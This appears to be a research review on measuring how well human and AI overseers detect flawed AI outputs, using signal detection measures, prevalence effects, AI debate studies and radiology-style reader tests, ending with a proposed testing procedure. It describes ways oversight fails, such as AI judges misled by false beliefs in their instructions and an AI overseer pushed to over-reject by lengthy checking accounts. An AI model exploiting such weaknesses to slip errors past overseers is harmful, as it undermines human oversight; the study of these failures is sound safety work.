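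Pesenti and colleagues analysed their galaxy study with a model of this type, giving each participant and each image its own intercept. If people differ in sensitivity, the model also needs the term d_i, which plays the same role as the random slopes in the regressions on confidence. The model's d' isn't directly comparable with an ordinary d', because it excludes differences between outputs from the noise. If w_j has a standard deviation of 1, a d' of 2 in the model corresponds to an ordinary d' of 1.41.

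### Adding up verdicts from different people

If overseers have different criteria, combining their verdicts to compute a single d' will usually give too low a result. This problem can arise when each overseer has judged only a few flawed outputs, because researchers may then want to combine the verdicts. For example, if two people each have a d' of 2, but one is reluctant to reject (c = 1) and the other is eager (c = −1), combining equal numbers of their verdicts gives a d' of about 1.3.

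| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant overseer | 50% | 2.3% | 2.00 |
| Eager overseer | 97.7% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Verdicts added together | 73.9% | 26.1% | 1.28 |

A training course that taught people to use the same criterion would raise the pooled d' even if nobody became better at spotting flaws.

Pooling can also produce a sensitivity that no individual overseer has, if overseers see different mixes of work. Suppose an automatic filter sends one overseer 100 suspicious outputs, half of them flawed, and sends a second overseer 100 ordinary outputs, 5% of them flawed. The first rejects half of the outputs at random and the second rejects 5% at random, so each has a d' of 0. Together they reject 46% of the flawed outputs and 21% of the sound ones, which gives a pooled d' of about 0.7 that is due entirely to the filter.

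Averaging people's d' values avoids both problems, but when each person is tested on only a few flaws, those values depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates. A model with crossed random effects is better because it estimates each person's criterion separately while combining the evidence about sensitivity.

### When flaws are rare

Most tests contain a far higher share of flawed outputs than most jobs do, so they may overstate how many flaws overseers catch at work. Research on visual search shows that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

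Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for targets at low (1–30%) and medium (40–60%) prevalence. The criterion was 1.80 standard deviations higher at low prevalence (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), so people needed much more evidence before they reported a target. Sensitivity did not change reliably (difference 0.13 standard deviations, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

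The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. The average also hides differences in sensitivity between studies. Searchers who rarely find anything may stop looking sooner as well as demanding more evidence. An overseer who stops reading a long report halfway through will miss the flaws in the second half, even with a lower criterion.

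Even when a higher criterion is the best response to rare flaws, it lets a larger share of them through. The next table shows this for an overseer with a d' of 2 whose criterion is 0 when half of the outputs are flawed and 1 when 2% are flawed.

| | Test with 50% flawed | Work with 2% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| d' | 2 | 2 |
| Criterion | 0 | 1 |
| Flawed outputs let through | 16% | 50% |
| Sound outputs rejected | 16% | 2.3% |
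| Accuracy | 84% | 97% |

If an employer expected the overseer to miss the same share of flaws at work as on the test, the actual share missed would be three times what they expected, even though the overseer's accuracy would look higher than before.

The prevalence people expect seems to matter as much as the actual prevalence. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. At low prevalence, people who get this feedback keep learning that there was nothing to find. But feedback isn't necessary if people already know the rate. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells without feedback. The students had been told what share to expect, and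 at a prevalence of 10% they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average.

When people have neither feedback nor advance information, the effect can reverse. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 people each classify 150 galaxies that an AI system had passed on to a human. Participants correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when these made up 10% of the images, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up 90%. The researchers suspect that people expected a roughly even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In an exploratory analysis, people in the groups with an uneven mix were more often wrong when they switched answers after a long run, which fits this explanation.

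This means testers can influence overseers, perhaps by accident. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images and get feedback on some items with known answers. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the unlabelled images, but people missed fewer of them when cancerous cells made up 50% of the feedback items instead of 20%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a similar result from an earlier series of seven attempted remedies. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and they also raised false alarms, as a lower criterion would. An overseer who has just practised on a training set in which half the items were flawed may therefore do better in the first days of work than later.

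Rare flaws can also make the reference labels less accurate. In the experiment with students, Epping and colleagues took majority votes of up to seven people. At a prevalence of 10%, these votes missed more cancerous cells than the average individual did. When each voter is more likely to miss a cancerous cell than to spot it, adding voters makes a miss more likely. If annotators seldom encounter flaws, taking their majority vote will tend to mislabel flawed outputs as sound.

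### Rare errors in AI output

The evidence on people who check AI output is thinner and less consistent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on a questionnaire about over-reliance on machines, cites an older experiment in which people monitoring an automated system detected more failures when it was less reliable, but even then did worse than people doing the task by hand.

In a test closer to modern oversight, Matzen and colleagues asked people to decide whether a cloudy image contained a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI system drew a box around any shape it identified as the T. In one experiment with 208 people, the system was right on 50% to 95% of the images, depending on the group. The easiest error to catch was a box around the wrong shape in an image without a T, since people only had to look inside the box. Nearly everyone caught these errors when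 the system was right half the time, but people caught significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time. But each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

When the system failed to mark a T that was there, people found it less than 70% of the time at every level of system accuracy. People working without AI help found about 74%. In this experiment, the kind of error therefore mattered more than how rare it was.

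A follow-up experiment with 587 people had mixed results. When all the system's errors were of one type, its accuracy had no significant effect on how many errors people caught, although the averages fell slightly for two of the three types. When most of the errors were unmarked Ts, people caught fewer of them if the system was right 90% of the time than if it was right 70%. When most were boxes around the wrong shape, people caught more of them with the more accurate system. The participants received no feedback, which may have weakened any prevalence effect.

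People's beliefs about the system's accuracy may have affected how well they handled its errors. In the group whose system was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy handled 67% of its errors correctly, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. The mistakes could also have caused the belief, because someone who overlooks errors will naturally conclude that there are few of them.

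Overseers also have less reason to make an effort when errors are rare. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. AI overseers may also respond to error rates. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI overseer checked more of the financial figures when told that errors were more common. If overseers check less when errors are rare, they have less evidence, so rarity would lower d' as well as raise the criterion.

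A test in which half the items are flawed is still the most efficient way to measure d', and the visual-search evidence suggests that d' will roughly carry over to work with few flaws if the overseer keeps looking as carefully. The hit rate, false-alarm rate and criterion will not carry over. To learn how many flaws overseers miss in practice, testers need to match the prevalence of flaws in the real work, the feedback overseers get there and the information they have about how often the AI is wrong. One way is to plant errors in the normal flow of work, keeping them rare enough that the overseer doesn't come to expect them.

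## What studies of oversight have found

Studies of oversight usually report accuracy, but many also publish enough counts to roughly calculate d' and c for the whole group, treating rejection of the AI's answer as the "yes" response. Because this calculation pools verdicts from different people, the group's d' probably understates a typical person's sensitivity.

### When people disagree with the AI

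The largest body of evidence comes from Berger and colleagues' reanalysis of ten datasets, which covers 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The subjects include skin cancer, colonoscopy, faked videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. On average, the AI was right in 77% of cases, and people's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases.

The d' of 0.43 given earlier comes from that third alone, in which people adopted 34% of the AI's right answers and resisted 80% of its wrong ones. It measures how well people settle disagreements with the AI, but excludes every mistake that the person and the AI both made.

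The same people look stubborn if a researcher counts only their disagreements with the AI, but too accepting if the researcher also counts the agreements. Of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong in about 23, and people initially gave the same wrong answer in about 10 of those. If people keep any answer that the AI confirms, as Berger and colleagues assume in their model, they end up rejecting 45% of the AI's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. That gives a d' of about 0.8 and a c of about +0.5, compared with a c of −0.63 for disagreements alone. The full count matters more to anyone relying on these people as a safeguard, because more than half of the AI's wrong answers got through.

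The 34% and 80% are also partly inferred. In six datasets, the same people answered with and without advice. In the other four, Berger and colleagues inferred the rates by comparing separate groups. They set the acceptance rate for a case to zero if the group with advice moved away from the AI's answer, or moved towards it by more than the initial disagreement allowed. This rule makes some random variation look like resistance to advice.

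Four of the datasets also tested AI advice with explanations, in 16 versions. Berger and colleagues found that the explanations did not clearly change either sensitivity or criterion overall.

### Asking a second person

Berger and colleagues propose replacing AI advice with a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person answers without AI advice and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure using answers that people had given without AI help.

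The procedure was more accurate than giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person's opinion in 20% to 49% of cases. That share was lowest for experienced colonoscopists, where the procedure gained 2.2 points, and highest for spotting fake hotel reviews, where it gained 6.6 points. The least accurate third of people gained 8 points, and the most accurate third gained 1.9.

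The second people were hardly better than the first at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right and in 53% of those where it was wrong, which gives a d' of 0.48. But the criterion rose from −0.63 to +0.31. A second person has no earlier answer to defend and so sides with the AI more often, which improves accuracy because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements.

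Berger and colleagues attribute the weakness of advice to both poor discrimination and too little use of advice. Judging by their figures, the tree's gain seems to come almost entirely from correcting the underuse. The people who settled disagreements were right about 62% of the time, the same as if they had always accepted the AI's answer. The tree beat the AI alone in some datasets, but on average it added little to the AI's accuracy.

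Real second reviewers might also behave differently from simulated ones. If they knew they saw only disputed cases, they might take more care or expect more AI errors, and either could change their d' or criterion.

### Interfaces that move the criterion

In the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, AI recommendations lowered the criterion for reporting a theme by 0.19 to 0.34 but did not significantly affect sensitivity. For someone with a d' of 1, the largest of these shifts would raise the share of real themes found from 25% to 37% and the share of false reports from 5% to 9%. This would be a slight improvement if half the puzzles contained the theme, but it would be harmful in a task where a false report is much worse than a miss, such as naming a suspect, Benk and Miller's example.

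People who received only a recommendation spent 28.9 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored the evidence without one. Sensitivity improved between the training and test trials in every group, and it improved most in the group that explored the evidence. But with only ten trials in each phase, the experiment can't show whether the extra time would eventually make people better judges.

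### AI confidence that people can use

An interface can also give people information about which AI answers are wrong. Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people who watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was the most common. Each person gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. They learned the right answer after each of 100 trials.

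One study varied the AI's type 2 sensitivity, which is how well its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, as measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This AUC does not measure how well people's own confidence tracks their accuracy.

Li and Steyvers also worked out how accurate an ideal user would be. In the simplest version, the user is right with a fixed probability h and knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence. The best rule is to take the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than one's own. If θ is the AI's accuracy and d is the distance between its confidence curves for right and wrong answers, the user's final accuracy is

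h × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)] / d − d/2

Φ(r) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below r, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The first part of the formula covers answers that the user keeps, and the second covers right answers taken from the AI. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each group.

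| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

More informative confidence from the AI raised people's final accuracy by up to 11 points, even though the AI itself was no more accurate. The AI in the last row was wrong nearly half the time, but its users did as well as the best of the other groups. They did clearly better than people whose AI was 66% accurate but had less informative confidence.

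People came close to the ideal, but the formula sets a fairly low standard. It doesn't include what people knew about which of their own answers were shaky, and someone who used that knowledge well could do better than the formula. People also had advantages that overseers often lack. They learned the right answer every time, so they could work out what the AI's confidence meant, and they saw the AI make a mistake in at least a third of trials. An overseer whose AI errs once in fifty outputs, and who seldom hears how cases turned out, would learn what its confidence means far more slowly.

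### One advocate or two

Researchers have proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides between them. Studies usually compare debate with a single AI advocate, which argues for the right answer half the time. Judging a single advocate is close to ordinary oversight, since the person has to accept or reject one system's answer.

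Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with a single advocate using 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 participants held mainstream views about the pandemic, and half were sceptical of vaccines and masks. Participants judged whether a claim was true, exchanged three rounds of messages with either two debating AI systems or one advocate (all GPT-4o), and then judged the claim again. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single advocate.

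How people judged changed much more than the fall of 1.4 points suggests. Rahman and colleagues report separate results for advocates who were right and wrong, so each final answer can be treated as accepting or rejecting the advocate's position. The first answers can serve as a baseline, with a person counted as rejecting the AI's position if their own first answer differed from it. The table applies the same method to Berger and colleagues' pooled figures.

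| | Wrong AI answers rejected | Right AI answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, first answers | 61% | 38% | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| Rahman and colleagues, after a single advocate | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Berger and colleagues, first answers | 57% | 27% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Berger and colleagues, after advice | 45% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.52 |

In both cases, hearing from the AI left sensitivity almost unchanged and made people more reluctant to reject. The change in d' for the single advocate was 0.09, smaller than its standard error of roughly 0.13. The criterion changed much more, which reduced the share of wrong positions that people rejected from 61% to 37%.

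People who argued with an AI advocate for three rounds were far more likely to change their answers than people who received plain advice, but only slightly better at judging when to change them. When the advocate argued against a person's first answer, the person switched in 75% of the cases where the advocate was right and 51% of those where it was wrong. With plain advice, the corresponding rates in the ten datasets were 34% and 20%.

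Part of debate's 10-point advantage over the single advocate may come from the design rather than better judgement, because choosing between a right and a wrong answer is easier than judging one answer alone. A d' of 0.67 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.68, so people with the same sensitivity who compared two independent arguments would be right about 68% of the time, close to the observed 70%. This calculation underestimates debate's benefit where people relied on what they already knew about the claim, since a second argument adds no separate evidence of that kind.

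People were also not randomly assigned to the debates. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 people who had already judged single advocates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These people were more practised and perhaps more able. This selection is less of a problem for the rise from 63.2% to 70.1% within the debate sessions, but less careful people may not gain the same amount.

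*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided practice effects by giving each person only one debate. People chose between two statements about a scientific or technical development, such as supersonic aircraft or quantum computers, and chose again after reading the debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group. Among 80 people who dealt with a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

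The gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group began well below the 50% that guessing would give, and the 95% interval for its final accuracy runs from roughly 48% to 68%. Another 232 people, who later took part in a group discussion, also answered before and after reading the same kind of debate. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a smaller gain but one based on more evidence.

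Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it. Majority votes in groups of three, taken without discussion, were correct 62.5% of the time. Giving more weight to confident votes raised this to 65.3%, but that was a net gain of only two correct votes out of 72.

### How far to trust a confident judge

Rahman and colleagues measured confidence with the Brier score, which mixes accuracy, calibration and discrimination. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a single advocate. They describe the first change as better calibration and the second as worse calibration. Subtracting the part of the score that depends only on accuracy shows how much of each change came from the confidence ratings.

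| | Brier score | Accuracy | Part due to accuracy | Calibration error minus resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 63.2% | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 70.1% | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before a single advocate | 0.266 | 61.4% | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After a single advocate | 0.335 | 60.0% | 0.240 | 0.095 |

More than half of the improvement after debate came from people being right more often, while nearly all of the deterioration after a single advocate came from their confidence ratings. The scores don't show whether people became overconfident, less able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, or both, but the calibration curves show marked overconfidence at the highest confidence ratings.

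The last column is positive in every row, so replacing everyone's ratings with the group's average accuracy would have given a better Brier score each time. The confidence scale may explain some of this. It ran from 0 to 100, but someone choosing between true and false should never think their answer less than 50% likely to be right. A person who enters 20 probably means "not very sure", but the Brier score counts it as a belief that the answer is probably wrong.

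Carro and colleagues looked at whether confident verdicts were more reliable. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 and 75% of those with at least 85. Only 27.6% of verdicts met the threshold of 85, including about 34% of right verdicts and 18% of wrong ones. An ROC curve made of straight lines through that single point has an area of 0.58 under it, and a smooth curve would have about 0.64, so confidence was only modestly useful for telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

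In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, people's confidence did not track their accuracy. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. If half of their verdicts were right, a study of this size would have had about a 75% chance of detecting an area under the ROC curve of 0.58. The two studies could therefore disagree by chance, or because they used different subjects, debates and rating scales.

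Neither result shows how well an individual knows when to doubt their own verdict. Each person judged only one debate, which is too few to calculate a d' or an AUROC2 for that person, so the studies can only compare confident people with unconfident people. Suppose half of the judges are experts who are right 90% of the time and always say "sure". The other half guess, are right 50% of the time and always say "unsure". None of them can tell which of their own verdicts are wrong, so each person's AUROC2 is 0.5, but pooling all the verdicts gives 0.74.

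Combining people's confidence ratings can also hide useful self-knowledge if some people use "quite sure" for a 50% chance of being right and others reserve it for near certainty. The result in Liu and colleagues could therefore come from people who can tell their good verdicts from their bad ones but use the scale in different ways.

Confidence also rose when accuracy didn't. In the study by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a single advocate, but only from 58 to 68 after debate. During group discussion it rose from 66 to 71. An organisation that rechecked only verdicts below a fixed confidence threshold would recheck fewer after such conversations, even though just as many were wrong.

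### AI overseers

AI models can judge far more outputs than people can, which makes d' and AUROC2 easier to estimate. But a model that judges well overall may make different mistakes from the people it is meant to replace. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges. When the debaters also knew those details, it reached 78.5% accuracy on debates, compared with 70.1% for people. Its verdicts matched the corresponding person's in about 66% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree about 61% of the time if they made their mistakes independently, which is a higher baseline than the 50% the researchers use. The model therefore reproduced little of the pattern of human errors, and testers couldn't use it to learn which flaws people miss.

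Carro and colleagues tested how AI judges respond to debate when their instructions give them a true or false belief, such as that humans have never built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chose between two more specific statements, one of which fitted that belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 93% of the time when the belief was true and 8% of the time when it was false.

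The AUROC2 of the AI judges was 0.83 to 0.89 when their instructions contained a true belief and 0.10 to 0.37 when the belief was false. The judges were more confident in verdicts that fitted the belief. Those verdicts were nearly always right when the belief was true, so confidence seemed to be an excellent guide to accuracy. When the belief was false, they were nearly always wrong, so the judges were most confident in their mistakes. If the area for the false belief had instead measured how well confidence separated verdicts that fitted the belief from those that didn't, it would have been 0.63 to 0.90.

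This means a judge can get a high AUROC2 from correct assumptions, with no ability to notice mistakes. The score also depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose a judge with a true belief and a judge with a false one each give 100 verdicts, and each follows its belief 93 times. Of the 100 right verdicts, 93 fit the judge's belief, and so do 93 of the 100 wrong ones. If confidence depends only on that fit, the combined AUROC2 is exactly 0.5. A human overseer with a mistaken view of how a type of fraud works could behave like the judge with the false belief. Rechecking that overseer's least confident verdicts would mostly turn up ones that were already right.

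Debate didn't reliably correct the AI judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did.

Chen and colleagues' study of restaurant recommendations is the clearest case of an AI overseer changing how readily it rejects outputs. Five models made 4,551 judgements on 19 tasks. They detected close to 100% of the flawed recommendations throughout. But longer accounts of how another model had checked the recommendation made the most susceptible model reject 96% of sound recommendations, up from 58%.

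An accuracy score would fall in this case, but it wouldn't show how uninformative the overseer's rejections had become. If 20% of all recommendations were flawed, about 30% of those rejected at the lower rate would be flawed. At the higher rate it would be 21%, almost the same as the share among all recommendations.

It is hard to say whether sensitivity also fell for this one model. If the hit rate was 99% in both conditions, d' would have dropped from 2.1 to 0.6. For d' to stay at 2.1, the hit rate would have had to rise to 99.995%, which no practical test could distinguish from 99%. The large number of judgements doesn't solve this. They also cover only 19 tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks as well as the total suggests.

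The model's high rate of rejecting flawed recommendations is unlikely to be a side effect of rejecting nearly everything, because 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the recommendation violated. The rejection rate alone would not show this, since a model that rejects 96% of outputs regardless of quality will also reject 96% of the flawed ones. Checking the stated reasons would work with people too, provided that testers limit the number of reasons, since a reviewer who lists ten objections may name the real flaw by luck.

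Longer accounts made these AI overseers more suspicious, whereas longer explanations made people more trusting in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. The extra length didn't help either group tell good work from bad.

### Where the results agree and what is missing

Across these studies, people's sensitivity to AI errors is low. Group values of d' range from about 0.4 for disagreements to 0.8 for all cases. If half the answers were wrong, someone with a d' of 0.8 who used the best criterion would catch only about two-thirds of the wrong answers and would reject about a third of the right ones. Individuals may do somewhat better than the group figures imply. The tasks were also often hard or unfamiliar, so a specialist checking routine work could do much better.

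Across the studies, the way AI presents its work can also change how readily people or models reject it without making them better judges. Recommendations, advocates and accounts of how the work was checked all had this effect. Judgment improved most clearly when the AI's confidence indicated which of its answers were likely to be wrong. Debate may help in a similar way, since the opposing side can point out a flaw that the judge would have missed. Both fit the earlier argument that overseers need evidence beyond the AI's answer.

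Hardly any of this research measures type 2 sensitivity in human overseers, as the next table shows.

| | Verdicts per person | What it measured about verdicts | What it measured about people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | About 10 to 504 | Accuracy, d' and c for disagreements | Nothing |
| Benk and Miller | 20 | d' and c for the word puzzles | Brier score |
| Li and Steyvers | 100 | Accuracy before and after advice | Ratings collected, but no measure of how well they separated right from wrong |
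| Rahman and colleagues | About 7 with one advocate, 9 with debate | Accuracy, with counts that allow a group d' | Brier score and calibration curves |
| Carro and colleagues | 1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of confident verdicts across people |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | Accuracy | Relation to accuracy across people |

Neither of two studies discussed earlier measured how well people's confidence tracks whether their verdicts on AI outputs are correct. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely a language model's answer was to be right, so the area under their curve measures how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones. Maier and colleagues calculated AUROC2, but for people's confidence in their own sums.

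Some of the missing measurements could come from existing data. The data from Li and Steyvers include 100 revised answers per person, each with a confidence rating. That is enough to calculate a rough individual AUROC2, but not the standard meta-d', because the task had four possible colours. Several of the datasets in Berger and colleagues also include confidence ratings or sliders, which the reanalysis reduced to yes-or-no answers. However, those datasets have only about 10 to 24 verdicts per person, and a usable estimate needs 100. The colonoscopy data have 504 verdicts from each of 21 doctors, but the doctors could express doubt only by answering "uncertain", which the analysis counted as a wrong diagnosis.

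## What a standard test of overseers would contain

There is no standard test of how well a person oversees an AI system. European law will require effective oversight but sets no level of performance. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect future tests to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment.

### From checklists to experiments

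An auditor with a checklist might ask whether an overseer has been trained on the system's limits, knows that people tend to trust AI too much, and has a stop button. These checks cost little, but someone who approves every output without reading it could pass them all. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded which bad outputs they noticed and whether they intervened. This tests oversight directly, but it requires people with research training, and the results may not hold in another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, since a software update or a new overseer could change the result.

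Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two approaches, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But someone who can't spot flaws can still clearly pass a checklist, so it seems better to decide whether to run an experiment based on how severe the possible harm is. Their case for having some testable standard is stronger. Without one, an organisation could defend almost any arrangement as compliant, and small businesses with no compliance department might put off using AI because they can't tell what the law requires.

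*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a week-long workshop on these questions, held in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The participants came from computing, psychology, philosophy and law. One working group proposed measuring the overseers' knowledge, motivation and workload, the organisation's costs, and the AI system's performance with and without oversight. It also recommended comparing designs, such as two interfaces. Another group concluded that legal criteria alone can't determine how much oversight is "sufficient", because any threshold involves a value judgement. The participants planned a software toolkit for testing oversight, but their list of measures doesn't specify how to score overseers' detection of bad outputs.

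One proposal for testing people who judge debates between AI systems would have the judge rate the truth of every claim, and their confidence in each rating, before choosing a winner. Researchers would then calculate d' and meta-d' from these ratings. This could help with any long output, because a reviewer of a 40-page report could give dozens of verdicts on its parts instead of one on the whole.

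However, claims from the same debate are not independent, since a judge who distrusts one debater may doubt everything that debater argues. If 20 debates contain ten claims each, and the correlation between verdicts within a debate is 0.2, the 200 verdicts estimate a rate about as precisely as 71 independent ones would. The proposal also treats meta-d' as a measure of calibration, but testers would have to check calibration separately.

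### How radiology tests readers and software

Radiologists and their regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years. To sell software in the United States that marks suspicious areas on scans, companies have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that doctors read scans better with it. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several doctors (the "readers") judge many patients' scans with and without the software. If every reader judges every case, the study gets the most statistical power from a given number of cases.

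The readers and the cases are both samples. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, explain that the results can apply to other doctors and patients only if both samples are representative and the analysis allows for variation in both. Free software can do this analysis. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, 17 radiologists read 500 cases, half of them malignant. The study cites advice to use at least four readers and preferably more. Four readers give only a rough idea of how much overseers differ.

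The FDA suggests that readers first make the decision they would make in practice, such as whether to call a patient back, and then immediately give a rating consistent with it. Researchers calculate error rates from the decisions and the ROC curve from the ratings. A study needs both because they can give different results. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, AI help modestly raised the area under the ROC curve but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy. Readers may have ranked patients better without changing many decisions, or the decisions may have been too coarse a measure to reveal a small gain.

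A recent dispute shows why regulators want such studies. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* that the FDA received a petition in October 2025 to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale under certain conditions. The agency refused on 1 April 2026. The petitioners had argued that radiologists readily detect changes in the software that affect safety. The FDA answered that the patient's true condition may not be known before the software's output leads to a misdiagnosis, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct mark from a false one without a biopsy. Overseers in other fields have the same difficulty, because ordinary work seldom reveals the flaws they missed.

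Much of the radiology design carries over to oversight, but four differences matter.

A reader study measures how well doctors detect disease, not how well they detect the software's mistakes. Suppose the software is right on 90% of both diseased and healthy patients, and a doctor working alone is right on 80% of each. If the doctor copied the software, their d' for disease would rise from 1.68 to 2.56, but they would catch none of its errors. An oversight test has to separate the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong. If the software is wrong on 10% of cases, only 50 cases in a study of 500 would show whether readers catch its mistakes.

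To get enough AI errors, testers have to select cases by how the AI performed. The FDA advises against this in studies of diagnostic aids, presumably because it would distort the estimate of how much the aid helps. In an oversight test, selecting cases this way does not in itself distort the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, because testers calculate the first only from flawed outputs and the second only from sound ones.

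Reader studies also have a more modest aim. According to Petrick and colleagues, they are meant to isolate the effect of an aid, not to measure doctors' absolute performance in the real world. An employer who wants to know how many flaws overseers will miss needs a measure of absolute performance.

Finally, a set of test outputs will go out of date much faster than a set of cancer scans, because the flaws in AI output can change with every new model, while cancer looks much the same from year to year.

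### A step-by-step procedure

The following procedure combines the radiology guidance, oversight proposals and statistical findings from earlier sections. Nobody has yet tried it as a whole.

1. Define the flaw. Before collecting any data, write down which errors the overseer should catch, by what standard, and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A test of fairness has to name one definition, because, as Langer, Lazar and Baum note, no system can satisfy all of them at once.

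2. Assemble the outputs. Take them from the system that the overseers will check. Include errors that the AI made itself as well as planted ones, and record the kind and origin of each. About half the outputs should be flawed. The people who label the outputs should not take the test. If they disagree about an output, keep it and report the results with and without it.

3. Recreate the job. Give overseers the screen, tools and time they have at work, and let them practise the rating scale on outputs that are not in the test. Don't tell them how many outputs are flawed. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists ignorance of prevalence among the uncontroversial features of a good reader study.

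4. Record the verdict and the confidence separately. The overseer accepts or rejects the output, then states on the same screen how likely it is to be flawed. That one figure serves for both the ROC curve and the confidence measures. The overseer should also mark the flaw, as readers in some radiology studies mark a lesion, so that testers can report how many hits identified the real flaw.

5. Fix the numbers and the analysis in advance. With 200 flawed and 200 sound outputs, the 95% interval for someone like Reviewer A would extend about 0.3 either side of d' and 0.06 either side of AUROC2. At five minutes per output, that takes 33 hours. A quarter as many outputs would take about eight hours and double the width of the intervals. It also helps to state which measure should change. Chen and colleagues, for example, set out two rival predictions for their AI overseers: detailed accounts of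 checking might make them gullible and lower d', or make them suspicious and shift the criterion.

6. Report both error rates, d' or the ROC area, c, AUROC2 and calibration, all with intervals. These should cover variation between overseers as well as outputs if testers want the results to apply to other people. Add the M-ratio only to compare groups or designs, with at least 100 verdicts per person in each condition, and not to rank individuals.

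7. Check the error rates at work. Plant occasional flaws in the normal flow of outputs, and remove any that the overseer accepts before they reach a user. If an overseer handles 10,000 outputs in a few months, 50 planted flaws would raise prevalence by only half a percentage point. They would give a hit rate accurate to about 13 points either way.

When the same people judge the same outputs with two interfaces, testers should leave enough time between sessions for memories of the outputs to fade. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. Testers should also present half the outputs first with one interface and half first with the other.

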